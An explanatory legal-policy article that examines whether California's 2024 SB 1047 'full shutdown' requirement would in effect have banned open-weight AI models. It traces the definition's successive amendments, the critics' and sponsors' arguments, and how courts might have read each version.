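# Did California's SB 1047 Shutdown Requirement Ban Open-Weight AI Models?

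## SB 1047, open-weight models and the shutdown claim

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies that train the largest AI models. Among other things, these companies would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting a model's training and stopping the trained model from running. Critics argued that nobody can shut down a model that anyone may download, so the bill would ban the release of such models. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. No court interpreted the requirement, so the main evidence of what it would have meant is its wording, which changed several times in seven months.

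### The bill and its path

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, authored the bill. California bills also have "sponsors", outside groups that promote them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the 2 April hearing, lists three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress.

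The bill dealt with catastrophes. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), has a defined term, "critical harm", for what it was meant to prevent:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on that same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, in ways that would be criminal for a person;
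- other harms of comparable gravity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

The bill imposed duties only on developers of "covered models". The final text defined these as models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A company that did less fine-tuning than this on someone else's model did not become a developer under the bill.

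Wiener explained the figure of 10^26 to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The largest models of the day had probably used about 10^25 operations, and safety testing had found warning signs in them but no hazardous capabilities as yet, so models ten times larger seemed a prudent place to begin. President Biden's executive order on AI already used the same number. The April text had no dollar threshold, and it also caught models that merely performed as well as one of 10^26 operations. By June the $100 million condition was in the bill. From 2027 a state agency could have moved the computing thresholds, but not the dollar ones. All this means that in the spring of 2024 the argument over open release concerned models that nobody had yet built. (Which open-weight models would later have qualified is a separate matter.)

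Before training began, a developer had to have protections against theft and misuse of the model, a written safety protocol, and the shutdown capability in place. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to install safeguards. The state's Attorney General could sue over violations.

The bill went through ten amended versions between introduction and enrolment, when the legislature fixes the final text for the governor. The table combines version dates from LegiScan's *Bill Texts* with votes from the action history on LegiPlex, a legislative tracking site.

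| Date in 2024 | Step | New version of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduction in the Senate | Introduced |
| 20 March | | Amended |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee, 9–0 | |
| 8 April | | Amended |
| 16 April | | Amended |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee, 11–0 | |
| 30 April | | Amended |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee, 5–0 | Amended |
| 21 May | Senate floor, 32–1 | |
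| 5 June | | Amended |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 8–0 | |
| 20 June | | Amended |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee, 9–1 | |
| 3 July | | Amended |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee, 11–3 | |
| 19 August | | Amended |
| 22 August | | Amended |
| 28 August | Assembly floor, 48–16 | |
| 29 August | Senate agreement to the Assembly's changes, 30–9 | |
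| 3 September | | Enrolled |
| 9 September | Presentation to the governor | |
| 29 September | Veto | |

Amendments on 20 June and in August rewrote SB 1047's definition of "full shutdown", so a critic who read the bill in May saw a different definition from one who read it in September. The veto doesn't settle whether the shutdown requirement banned open-weight models, since Newsom (2024) mentions neither shutdown nor open weights in *SB 1047 Veto Message*.

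### Why nobody can recall published weights

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers, which the bill calls "model weights". Training adjusts these weights, and they help determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. They are stored in a very large file, and anyone with that file, suitable software and enough computing hardware can run the model.

A developer can let the public use a model without releasing its weights. It keeps the weights on machines that it owns or rents, and users send requests over the internet and receive only the answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, lists what a host can do: monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke a user's access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Shutdown is the simplest of these, because every user depends on machines that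 the developer can switch off.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for download. In 2024 most people on both sides of the debate called such models "open source", and the bill's early June text defined an open-source model as one that is freely available and that others may freely modify and redistribute. People can run an open-weight model privately on their own hardware, adapt it to a neglected language, study it, audit it, and avoid depending on a handful of companies. They can do this because they no longer need the developer for anything, which is also why shutdown is difficult.

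The developer then loses all of a host's powers over the downloaded copy. The new holder can fine-tune it, remove its safeguards, compress it to run on cheaper machines, build it into other software and pass the result on, and the developer may never find out. The developer cannot recall the file, because removing the original does not delete copies on other people's disks. It also cannot stop a copy from running, because the holder's computer does not need to contact the developer's.

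*MAIAM*'s point about removable safeguards suggests that a developer could not build an effective off-switch into the release itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) supports the same conclusion, finding that protective tools shipped with open weights are trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. A remote off-switch would be one of these tools, and the people a shutdown was meant to stop would have the most reason to remove it.

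Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can still make further copies harder to find by taking a model down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. However, a takedown does not remove copies that people have already stored or rehosted, and a motivated person can still get one. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, was drawing over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when *Open Technical Problems* appeared. Even if many of those were repeat downloads by the same users, no developer could trace every copy, let alone shut them all down.

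### The claim in three steps

An early form of the objection came from the California Chamber of Commerce. In a letter to legislators that CalChamber (2024) summarized on 3 April, it complained that developers would have to build full shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for downstream uses beyond their control, which would impede open source. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li later put it more strongly. As Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports her position, the "kill switch" provision would kill open-source AI, because developers cannot control their models after release. ("Kill switch" was never a defined term in the bill, though the Senate Judiciary Committee had itself used the phrase to explain "full shutdown" in April.)

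Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The bill requires the developer of a covered model to be able to shut down every copy of it.
2. Nobody can shut down every copy of a model whose weights are public.
3. Therefore no developer could lawfully release a covered model with open weights.

The first step in the critics' argument is that the bill required developers to be able to shut a model down. It did not order them to do so on release, and a developer could have complied for years without ever shutting one down. But if shutdown is impossible, requiring the capability is enough for the critics' argument.

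The final text required developers to implement the shutdown capability before training began, when no copies of the model exist and the developer controls everything. A developer could argue that it had met the duty by then, and that losing the capability on release was no breach. This argument looks weak to me, and a judge would probably agree.

The same text required the developer to re-evaluate its capabilities and safeguards every year and to submit annual statements of compliance. These duties make little sense if the shutdown capability could lapse on the day of release. If the first two steps of the argument hold, the third almost follows.

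Hardly anyone disputed the second step, that a developer cannot shut down copies of a model on other people's computers. The research on recall cited above dates from 2026, but the point was already widely accepted in 2024. The bill's defenders answered Li by saying that the bill did not require developers to do this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the hearing of 18 June, described the duty as covering only models that developers "themselves control". Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that supported the bill, likewise denied that open-source models would be subject to emergency shutdown. After the veto, the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also described the requirement as applying to models that firms "directly control".

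The disagreement is about the words "every copy" in the first step. A developer that publishes its weights usually runs some copies itself, and it can shut those down. An open-weight developer could therefore comply if the duty covered only those copies, but none could if it also covered copies on other people's computers.

### Ban in words, ban in effect, discouragement

People who said SB 1047 would "ban open source" could have meant quite different things, and evidence about one meaning may be irrelevant to another.

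SB 1047 did not literally ban open-weight models, because the enrolled bill contains no prohibition on publishing weights. It did forbid developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that rule applied equally to models run on a company's own servers. The bill also reserved a seat for a member of the open-source community on the Board of Frontier Models, a state body it would have created.

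The three-step argument is that SB 1047 would in effect have banned open-weight models, by imposing a duty that no open-weight developer could perform. The duty never mentions open weights, and the argument can be correct even if Wiener had no hostile intention. It does depend on the definition of "full shutdown". That definition changed, so the argument may be right about one version of the bill and wrong about another.

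A weaker but perhaps more defensible claim is that SB 1047 would have discouraged open release without banning it, because its other duties, especially the duty of reasonable care, would have made open release legally risky enough for some developers to avoid it. Brookings accepts a version of this argument, which does not depend on the shutdown requirement. A jury might find that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions was not reasonable care, which would make open release harder, at least where existing tort law did not already impose a similar standard.

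The last two claims are easily merged, as in CalChamber's complaint, which cited the shutdown capability and liability for downstream uses in a single sentence as joint reasons why developers could not readily open-source their models. An amendment that limited the shutdown requirement to the developer's own copies would address the first reason but not the second. A developer's well-founded fear of a lawsuit over released weights would also not be evidence that the bill required the developer to switch them off.

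## How the definition of "full shutdown" changed

From introduction to enrolment, SB 1047 required the developer of a covered model to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". That requirement hardly changed, but the definition of "full shutdown" went through four wordings, which differ mainly in whose copies of a model they cover.

| Version (2024) | What had to stop | Whose copies counted | Exemption for models shown to be safe |
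|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February to May | "a covered model, including all copies and derivative models" | Copies on devices in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" | Yes |
| 5 June | As before | Copies on devices of the original developer or a computing cluster operator, except under certain standard licences | Yes |
| 20 June (proposed 18 June) | "Any of": training, "a covered model", derivatives | Derivatives only if "controlled by a developer"; no stated limit for the covered model | No |
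| August and enrolled bill | "All of" the same three | Covered model and derivatives, each only if "controlled by a developer" | No |

### February to May: copies held by "a person"

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as introduced by Senator Wiener on 7 February, defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation of a covered model, including all copies and derivative models", on any computer or storage device "within custody, control, or possession of a person". This included machines that one party provides to another remotely by agreement, so the definition covered rented servers as well as owned ones.

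The bill defined two of these terms, both broadly. A "person" was any individual, company, association or other nongovernmental organization, which, read literally, includes the owner of nearly every private computer. A "derivative model" was any copy of a model, modified or not, or any combination of a model with other software. The bill expressly excluded only entirely independently trained models from this term.

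This wording stayed in the bill all spring. The 16 April version, by then the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), has the same definition. The 5 June print shows the words "a person" as deleted, so they were still in the 16 May text. The Senate therefore passed the bill on 21 May with the broadest of the four definitions. The same definition was in the bill when the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) made its complaint in early April.

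### The limited duty exemption

In the spring text, the shutdown duty applied only until a model qualified for what the February bill called a "positive safety determination". In April the California Legislature renamed this the "limited duty exemption". The February text required developers to consider whether their models qualified, but the April text made this optional.

To qualify, a developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if people could use it to cause one of the bill's catastrophic harms and that harm would be significantly harder to cause without access to a covered model.

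A developer could make this case either before or after training. Before training, it could compare the planned model with an existing one. The planned model had to be weaker on all the relevant benchmarks and, from April, no greater in general capability. The existing model had to either already have the exemption or be too small for the bill to cover and "manifestly" lack hazardous capabilities. After training, the developer could test the finished model. In both cases, it had to certify the result under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a state office that the bill would have created.

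The test was especially hard for open-weight developers to pass. Developers had to allow a reasonable margin for safety and account for what other people might later do to the model. A capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. So a company could not qualify by training its model to refuse dangerous requests if further fine-tuning would undo the refusals.

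Still, some models might have passed. Suppose a company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, had experts try to fine-tune it into a useful tool for weapons or hacking, and found that it remained poor at both and had no other dangerous abilities. The company could certify this, which would end its shutdown duty, and then publish the weights without having to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers. Even on the critics' reading, the spring text blocked open release only for covered models whose developers could not show that the models were safe. No models of that size existed yet, so it is hard to guess how many would have passed.

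The exemption did not fully remove the recall problem. A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith before training could stay in compliance, but it had to report the error within 30 days of completing training and stop operating the model until it met the full set of duties. Those steps would not have stopped any copies people had already downloaded.

On 5 June, two weeks before the exemption ended, the legislature relaxed the standard for it. A developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that its model lacked hazardous capabilities and would not come close to them. A new definition specified that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

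### 5 June: two named parties and a licence exception

The California Legislature's 5 June text kept the first half of the definition, including "copies and derivative models". It replaced "a person" with a "nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster".

A nonderivative model developer is whoever made the original model, not someone who copied it, adapted it lightly or built it into an application. Under the same amendments, a company that fine-tuned a model with more than 25 percent of the computing power of the original training had made a new model. Operators of computing clusters, which are large groups of linked machines that can train AI models, appear in the definition because they had their own duty to be able to carry out a full shutdown in an emergency. This suggests that "a person" had always been a loose way of referring to these two parties.

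A second paragraph, which removed some copies from the definition, mattered more to open-weight developers. A full shutdown no longer included stopping a covered model that people used under a licence, if the licence was "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and the parties had not negotiated it separately.

The exception covered models that anyone could have on standard terms. A company that licenses software to a particular business chooses that customer and may negotiate the price and permitted uses. Under an open-source licence, the owner instead publishes the terms once, and anybody who accepts them may use the software. If a developer put its weights online under a licence like this, a full shutdown would not have to include the copies that strangers downloaded.

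*California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, an article by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, also presented the exception as a response to open-source developers' worries about shutdown.

However, the exception was an awkward way to help them. The bill already defined open-source models, but the exception did not use that definition. It depended instead on how users had obtained permission, which is a poor guide to whether a developer can switch a copy off. A developer that vetted applicants before letting them download the weights would arguably have granted each licence at its discretion and so lost the exception, even though it could not recall those copies either. A hosted chatbot open to everyone on standard terms of use might have qualified, even though its developer could switch it off in minutes.

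The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted CalChamber's objection that the exclusions were "unnecessarily difficult to interpret as drafted" and "altogether insufficient". CalChamber had a point about the difficulty, which it illustrated by misquoting the clause, referring to a licence not "created" by the licensor where the bill has "granted". As for sufficiency, CalChamber wanted liability to rest with the user who intended harm, which no definition of "shutdown" could have achieved.

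### 18–20 June: the privacy committee's rewrite

The bill reached the privacy committee on 18 June. The committee's analysis called the shutdown requirement "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community" and proposed a new definition. The old one went, along with the licence exception. A full shutdown would now mean that "any of the following" stopped operating:

- the training of a covered model;
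- "a covered model" itself;
- "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer".

The committee passed the bill with its amendments that day, and the amended text appeared on 20 June, presumably with this list as proposed. The list seems to have remained in the bill into July. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that reports on media law, summarized the bill after the Assembly Judiciary Committee's 2 July vote and still presented the items as alternatives.

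The new term "covered model derivative" included copies that someone had fine-tuned below the bill's threshold, changed in other ways or combined with other software. It also included unmodified copies, so a file that a stranger had only downloaded was a derivative. The committee attached the words "controlled by a developer" to derivatives but not to "a covered model", so critics could still dispute the wording.

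One of the committee's two reasons for the rewrite was to let developers build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model. CalChamber had complained that developers would have to build it "into their models".

The new definition drops the old reference to computers and storage devices and mentions no other hardware. It achieves the committee's aim by requiring the model to stop but letting the developer choose how. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August text, also notes that the bill did not prescribe specific ways to perform a shutdown.

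Strictly speaking, the spring definition had not required a switch inside the model either. CalChamber's complaint makes more sense given that definition's broad reach. If a developer must be able to stop copies on machines it neither owns nor rents, a switch inside the model is about the only device that could do this, even in principle. Permission to use hardware does not help a developer stop those copies, so the committee's other reason mattered more to open-weight developers.

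That other reason was to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control, which the new wording does directly. The committee used the same limit elsewhere in its rewrite, requiring developers to protect the derivatives they controlled against theft and misuse and to report safety incidents that affected those derivatives. But neither the June proposal nor the enrolled bill defines "controlled".

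The limit was even more necessary because the committee was making developers responsible for derivatives in general. The earlier text counted an unmodified copy as a derivative and exempted derivatives from most of the bill's duties, so a developer could have trained a model, copied it onto a second set of machines and argued that the copy was exempt. The committee closed this loophole by applying the bill to both covered models and their derivatives. It also narrowed "developer" to whoever performs the initial training of a covered model or fine-tunes one above the threshold. The earlier definition covered anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, with some exceptions.

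The committee also wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because the models they download would not contain an "immutable kill switch". For companies that publish models, the relevant assurance was the committee's statement that the duty covered only models they "themselves control".

### The end of the exemption

The same amendments removed the limited duty exemption. The committee found it confusing that developers should assess a model before training it, when the model does not yet exist. It quoted CalChamber, which called this a "catch-22" because a developer needed to train the model to test it, but could not train it until it had determined that the model qualified for the exemption. CalChamber said this would stop developers from training frontier models at all.

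That was an overstatement. Under the 5 June text, the comparison before training was optional. A developer could train a model without the exemption, as long as it met all the duties in the meantime, including the shutdown capability, and then test the finished model and claim the exemption. CalChamber was right, though, that few developers could know in advance how a new frontier model would perform.

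The bill rested on the idea that models above a certain size are inherently risky, so the committee also objected in principle to exempting some of them completely.

The June amendments helped open-weight developers by excluding derivatives beyond their control from the definition of "full shutdown." But the amendments also removed developers' option to end the shutdown duty by showing that a model was safe, so the duty now applied even to harmless covered models. After that, whether developers could publish a covered model's weights and still meet the shutdown requirement depended only on the definition.

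### August: control over the model itself

The definition last changed in August. In the bill that the California Legislature passed, a full shutdown means stopping the training of a covered model, the operation of "a covered model controlled by a developer", and the operation of derivatives that a developer controls. The new wording probably first appeared in the 19 August version of the bill, since the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* already limits the requirement to models and derivatives under the developer's control. The summary concludes from this limit that the duty did not extend to open-weight copies outside the developer's control.

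Changing "any of" to "all of" made the duty stricter. Under the June list, stopping any one item was literally a full shutdown, so a developer that could only halt a training run might have claimed to have the capability. After the change, the developer had to be able to stop everything on the list. But adding the words "controlled by a developer" made the duty narrower, because it gave the covered model the same limit that the June version already applied to derivatives.

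The sponsors did little to publicize the new definition. Nathan Calvin wrote the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Its section on open source covers the fine-tuning thresholds and the move of a planned public computing cluster to the University of California, but the shutdown definition does not appear anywhere in the overview.

Calvin does mention a related change concerning the courts. The June proposal allowed the Attorney General, after harm or an imminent threat to public safety, to seek a court order for a full shutdown or for the deletion of a model and its weights. So until August, the definition affected both what a judge could order and what a developer had to prepare. The August amendments removed both from the listed remedies, although courts could still have issued injunctions.

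The August text may also contain a drafting error that affects the definition. To count as a derivative, a copy had to be fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The enrolled bill adds that this fine-tuning must have cost more than $10 million. Taken literally, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million would not be a derivative under that clause, and the developer might not have needed to be able to shut it down. The drafters can hardly have intended this, since the $10 million figure was there to keep small companies from becoming developers. A court would probably have read the clause with that purpose in mind.

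Unlike the June proposal, the enrolled bill required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, as appropriate, the risk that stopping a model or particular derivatives could disrupt critical infrastructure. The developer's safety protocol also had to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would enact a full shutdown. Every version since February had included a similar requirement.

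## Whether the text reached copies outside the developer's control

The critics' claim depends on whether a "full shutdown" included copies of a model on other people's computers. No court ever had to decide this, so the best test is to read each version of the definition roughly as a judge would have. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and opposed the bill, described the method in a letter to Senator Wiener. A court begins with the ordinary meaning of the words and, if that doesn't settle the matter, looks at context, the statute's purpose and the legislative history. Judges also try to read a statute so that every phrase has an effect, and they are reluctant to conclude that a legislature demanded something impossible.

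### February to May: whose computers?

In the spring text, a full shutdown covered every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". A developer could therefore publish its weights and still comply only if "a person" meant the party with the duty rather than anyone at all.

Critics could read custody "of a person" literally, since the bill's broad definition of a person included a student who had downloaded a model. Another provision in the California Legislature's 8 April text required protections against the escape of weights "from the developer's custody". Lawyers usually presume that such a difference in wording within a statute is deliberate.

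Another clause in the April text also suggests that the requirement covered copies outside the developer's control. Developers had to re-examine their safeguards and capabilities periodically, as far as reasonably necessary to ensure that users could not "remove or bypass" them. These included the shutdown capability, which someone who runs downloaded weights on a private machine has arguably bypassed.

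Critics could also appeal to the bill's purpose. SB 1047 aimed to prevent catastrophes, and its list of reportable safety incidents included the theft and escape of model weights. If a dangerous model left its developer's control, shutting down only the developer's own copies would not help much. A legislature worried about this might well have wanted the shutdown requirement to cover every copy.

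The same phrase can also be read more narrowly, with "a person" meaning the party that has to carry out the shutdown. The words about custody, control and possession would then clearly serve to identify the machines that party must be able to stop. If "a person" meant anybody, those words would exclude almost nothing, because nearly every computer is in somebody's possession. They would exempt copies on government machines, since the definition of "person" leaves out government bodies, but it is hard to see why a legislature would want a switch for every private laptop and none for the servers of a state university.

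The end of the definition also favours this reading. It adds any computer "remotely provided by agreement", such as a cloud server that a developer rents but doesn't possess. This addition is needed only if the definition is otherwise limited to the developer's own machines, because a definition covering everybody's machines would already include the cloud company's server.

The literal reading also causes trouble for developers that never publish anything. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a closed model. The thieves are persons too, so the developer would at once lose the capability to carry out a full shutdown, however good its security had been. The bill dealt with theft in other ways, by requiring cybersecurity protections beforehand and a report to the state afterwards. It also required developers to "provide reasonable requirements" to people who made derivative models, so the drafters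 expected other people to be adapting these models. (That is weaker evidence than it looks, since customers can fine-tune some models without ever leaving the developer's servers.)

If the drafters meant only the party with the duty, they probably avoided "the developer" because they wanted one word that covered both developers and cluster operators, as the June amendments suggest.

A judge would probably have accepted the narrower reading, mainly because the literal one makes the custody phrase nearly useless and the duty impossible to fulfill. But the critics' reading was closer to the plain wording, so from February to May it was arguable that the shutdown duty included strangers' copies. Even if it did, the duty applied only to covered models that had not qualified for the safety exemption.

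A September 2024 Brookings commentary states that the versions before 20 June had "unambiguously" required developer control and that opponents misrepresented this. The spring text does not support the first claim, since its definition of full shutdown does not contain the word "developer". Brookings may have meant the 5 June text, which did name the developer, but that version also named cluster operators and lasted 15 days.

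### What the early critics relied on

Some critics built their case on the spring wording, which was very helpful to them, but the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who runs the research lab Answer.AI, did not. His submission, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), which he sent to the bill's authors in a personal capacity on 29 April, mentions "mandatory shutdowns" once, in a list of burdens alongside reporting and compliance with official guidance.

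Howard's main worry is liability. He compares an AI model to a word processor or a web browser, whose maker can't ensure that nobody will misuse it. If the law holds makers responsible for misuse, he argues, only big companies with well-funded legal teams will be able to make such tools. He also thinks the definition of a covered model is too broad and that fear of legal trouble would discourage openness. He ends by listing four provisions that concern him: the definition of a covered model, the duties before training, the civil penalties and the state's power to charge fees. The shutdown duty was one of the duties before training, but Howard doesn't single it out, and he never argues that a developer would have to recall published weights.

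That argument was central to the AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. The Alliance is a group of companies, universities and other organizations, including IBM and Meta, that promotes open AI development. Its statement addresses the bill's wording before 5 June. It describes the duty as a control that would halt a model "and all derivative models", and objects that developers no longer control a model once a third party has downloaded it. Before any such provision passed, the Alliance wanted to know how an open-source developer could comply.

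Unlike many critics, the AI Alliance also considered the exemption, but it doubted that more than a few models, if any, would qualify, partly because of the rule about capabilities that appear only after expert fine-tuning. The Alliance accepted that no open model had yet been trained with 10^26 operations, but thought the bill would freeze open development at its 2024 level.

The Alliance's request was modest. If the legislature kept the bill's structure, the Alliance wanted it to limit developers' obligations to "instances where developers have control". The amendments of 20 June and August more or less did this for shutdown. But the Alliance justified its request by saying that developers would otherwise be liable for all kinds of downstream uses, so it mixed the shutdown argument with the liability argument, as the Chamber of Commerce had in its complaint.

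The argument from recall was one of several in the spring debate that people summed up as "the bill bans open source", and answering it would not have satisfied someone like Howard.

### Wiener's letter of 20 May

By mid-May, the bill's author had responded to the charge that the bill banned open source. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) answered "Absolutely not." He wrote that developers of the most powerful models would have to be able to shut them down only while the models remained in their possession, "not after they have been open sourced". He said he and his staff had deliberately written the requirement so that open-source developers could comply. He called it friendlier to them than to closed developers, presumably because publishing the weights would end the duty.

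That last point is slightly overstated. A company that publishes its weights usually keeps running the model on its own servers, and nothing in the spring text suggests that the duty would have ended for those copies.

The letter is useful evidence of what Wiener intended. He wrote it the day before the Senate vote and more than two weeks before the first amendment to the definition of full shutdown, so he wasn't inventing an intention to fit the amended text. The letter is less reliable as a description of the bill at that date. Wiener wrote that the duty covered only models in the possession of "the original non-derivative developers", but the definition still referred to "a person", and the corresponding phrase, "nonderivative model developer", wasn't added until 5 June. He said he was considering changes to the definitions of covered models and derivative models, but didn't mention changing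 the definition of full shutdown.

Wiener's letter would not have carried much weight in court either. California courts generally discount one legislator's account of what a bill means, even if that legislator wrote the bill, because the others may have voted with a different understanding. Wiener also committed himself to protecting open release only "in the vast majority of cases".

Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, replied on 17 June, the day before the privacy committee's hearing. By now he was arguing that SB 1047 could block every open-source frontier model, but his reason had nothing to do with recalling copies. As he read the bill, developers had to show that a model could not cause harm before they released it. Since anyone can cheaply fine-tune a released model for almost any purpose, no developer could show this, and so none could release. (He made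 the claim conditionally, because he suspected that the bill's definition of an AI model left out most large models altogether.)

Howard and Wiener were partly discussing different requirements. Howard quotes Wiener's assurance that he had "deliberately crafted this aspect of the bill" so that open-source developers could comply. In Wiener's letter, "this aspect" is the shutdown requirement, but Howard applies the sentence to safety checks before release. Wiener could therefore have been right about shutdown without having answered Howard's point about safety checks.

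Howard separately objects that developers had to meet the shutdown duty before training. He argues that training only adjusts a list of numbers, which needs no shutdown controls unless the developer has already connected the model to outside systems. Whether or not this objection is sound, it applies equally to a model whose weights never leave the company.

### 5 June: large clusters and standard licences

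The 5 June text replaced "a person" with the original developer or "a person that operates a computing cluster". This change alone took most private computers out of the definition, including students' laptops and university departments' servers. The California Legislature defined a computing cluster as a set of machines with very fast connections that could together perform at least 10^20 operations per second. In 2024, that required tens of thousands of the best AI chips.

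The wording still covered some copies run by third parties. Suppose a start-up downloads a covered model and runs it on a huge cluster rented from a cloud company. On a literal reading, a full shutdown included stopping that copy, because it was on a cluster operator's machines, and the original developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown. The more sensible reading is that each party was responsible for its own machines, since it would be odd to require a developer to be able to shut down machines in a cloud company's data centre.

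Even if the shutdown requirement generally reached copies outside the developer's control, the licence exception excluded copies that people obtained on standard terms, as in an ordinary open-weight release. The claim that the requirement banned open-weight models was therefore wrong about any developer that published its weights for everyone under a single licence.

One could still argue that the text reached copies outside the developer's control if the developer had vetted applicants, because vetting might have lost the developer the exception. Even then, the text would have covered only copies on large clusters or on the machines of other companies that train their own models. That is much narrower than a ban on open weights, and the wording was removed before anyone had much time to argue about it.

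### 20 June: "a covered model" without a limit

In the privacy committee's list of three things to stop, the words "controlled by a developer" limited the derivatives but not "a covered model".

Y Combinator, an investor in young start-ups, had warned that the "kill switch" and the safety evaluations together could amount to a de facto ban on open-source development. Wiener (2024) replied to Y Combinator and a16z, another investment firm, on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that the shutdown provision applied only to models within the developer's control, that this was "always my intent", and that the committee's recent amendment had made the point "crystal clear". He also said he believed that no version had required developers to be able to shut down derivative models that had left their control.

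Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied in a letter on 2 August that Wiener's statement was "not accurate" given the text. He argued that the shutdown requirement applied to all covered models, whoever controlled them, because the limit to models under a developer's control applied only to derivatives.

This is a respectable legal argument, because the committee put a limit on one entry in its list but not on the entry directly above, and judges normally take such a difference seriously. Wiener's wording doesn't help him much, since his letter switches from "derivative models", which the amendment had clearly dealt with, to "a model", which it hadn't.

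The main difficulty for Andreessen Horowitz is the definition of a derivative. Suppose a company trains a covered model and publishes the weights, and a student downloads them:

1. The file on the student's computer is an unmodified copy of a covered model.
2. Under the June text, an unmodified copy of a covered model is a "covered model derivative".
3. Stopping a derivative is part of a full shutdown only if a developer controls it.
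4. The student is not a developer, and the company that trained the model has no control over the student's computer.
5. So the company does not need to be able to stop the student's copy.

Andreessen Horowitz does not discuss this argument in its letter, but the firm could have replied to it. The June text defined a covered model by the computing power and cost of its training, and that training produced the student's file. So the file seems to be both a covered model and a derivative of one, and nothing in the bill prevented this. The reply also fits ordinary speech, because most people would not say that a model has been shut down if it is still running on 10,000 computers.

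However, this reply would leave the committee's limit on derivatives, the words "controlled by a developer", with no effect. If every copy of a covered model is itself "a covered model", any copy that the limit excluded would come back in through the entry above. So would any lightly fine-tuned copy, since a little extra training doesn't undo the original 10^26 operations. A judge who wanted every phrase to have an effect would look for another meaning of "a covered model", most obviously the set of weights that the developer itself has at the end of training.

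That meaning is slightly artificial, because no one copy of a computer file is the original. The developer's own servers also run copies, which are derivatives under the June definition. This makes no practical difference, since the developer controls those copies and would have to be able to stop them anyway.

Other parts of the June text support this narrower meaning. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection required developers to protect "the covered model", along with the derivatives they controlled, against theft and misuse. A developer can't guard a file on a stranger's computer against theft, so the committee must have been thinking of the covered model as something the developer holds. That would explain why it saw no need to add a limit.

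Andreessen Horowitz's argument depends on reading one line strictly and the line that introduces it loosely. If the introductory words "any of" were also read literally, a developer could have complied by being able to halt its own training run, and copies held by strangers would be irrelevant.

### What a judge and a cautious lawyer would have made of it

If a judge had found the June text ambiguous, the committee's analysis would probably have decided the matter. Courts tend to give committee reports more weight than an author's letters, because legislators have the reports available when they vote. The analysis's assurances to developers and the open-source community make clear that the committee did not want developers to recall published weights. Andreessen Horowitz would probably have lost on shutdown under the method it sets out in its own complaint about vagueness.

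A lawyer advising an open-weight developer might still have worried that the requirement reached copies outside the developer's control. A court consults legislative history only if the statute's wording is ambiguous, and a judge might have found "a covered model" clear. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also mentioned only "covered model derivatives" outside the developer's control when it explained in its analysis what the new definition excludes. An opponent could quote that sentence to argue that the limit was never meant to apply to covered models.

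Misreading the law could have had serious consequences. Every year, the developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying. Perjury requires a knowingly false statement, as Wiener pointed out in July, so an honest mistake about the meaning of "a covered model" would not have been a crime. Still, few executives would be comfortable signing while their lawyers were unsure what the law meant.

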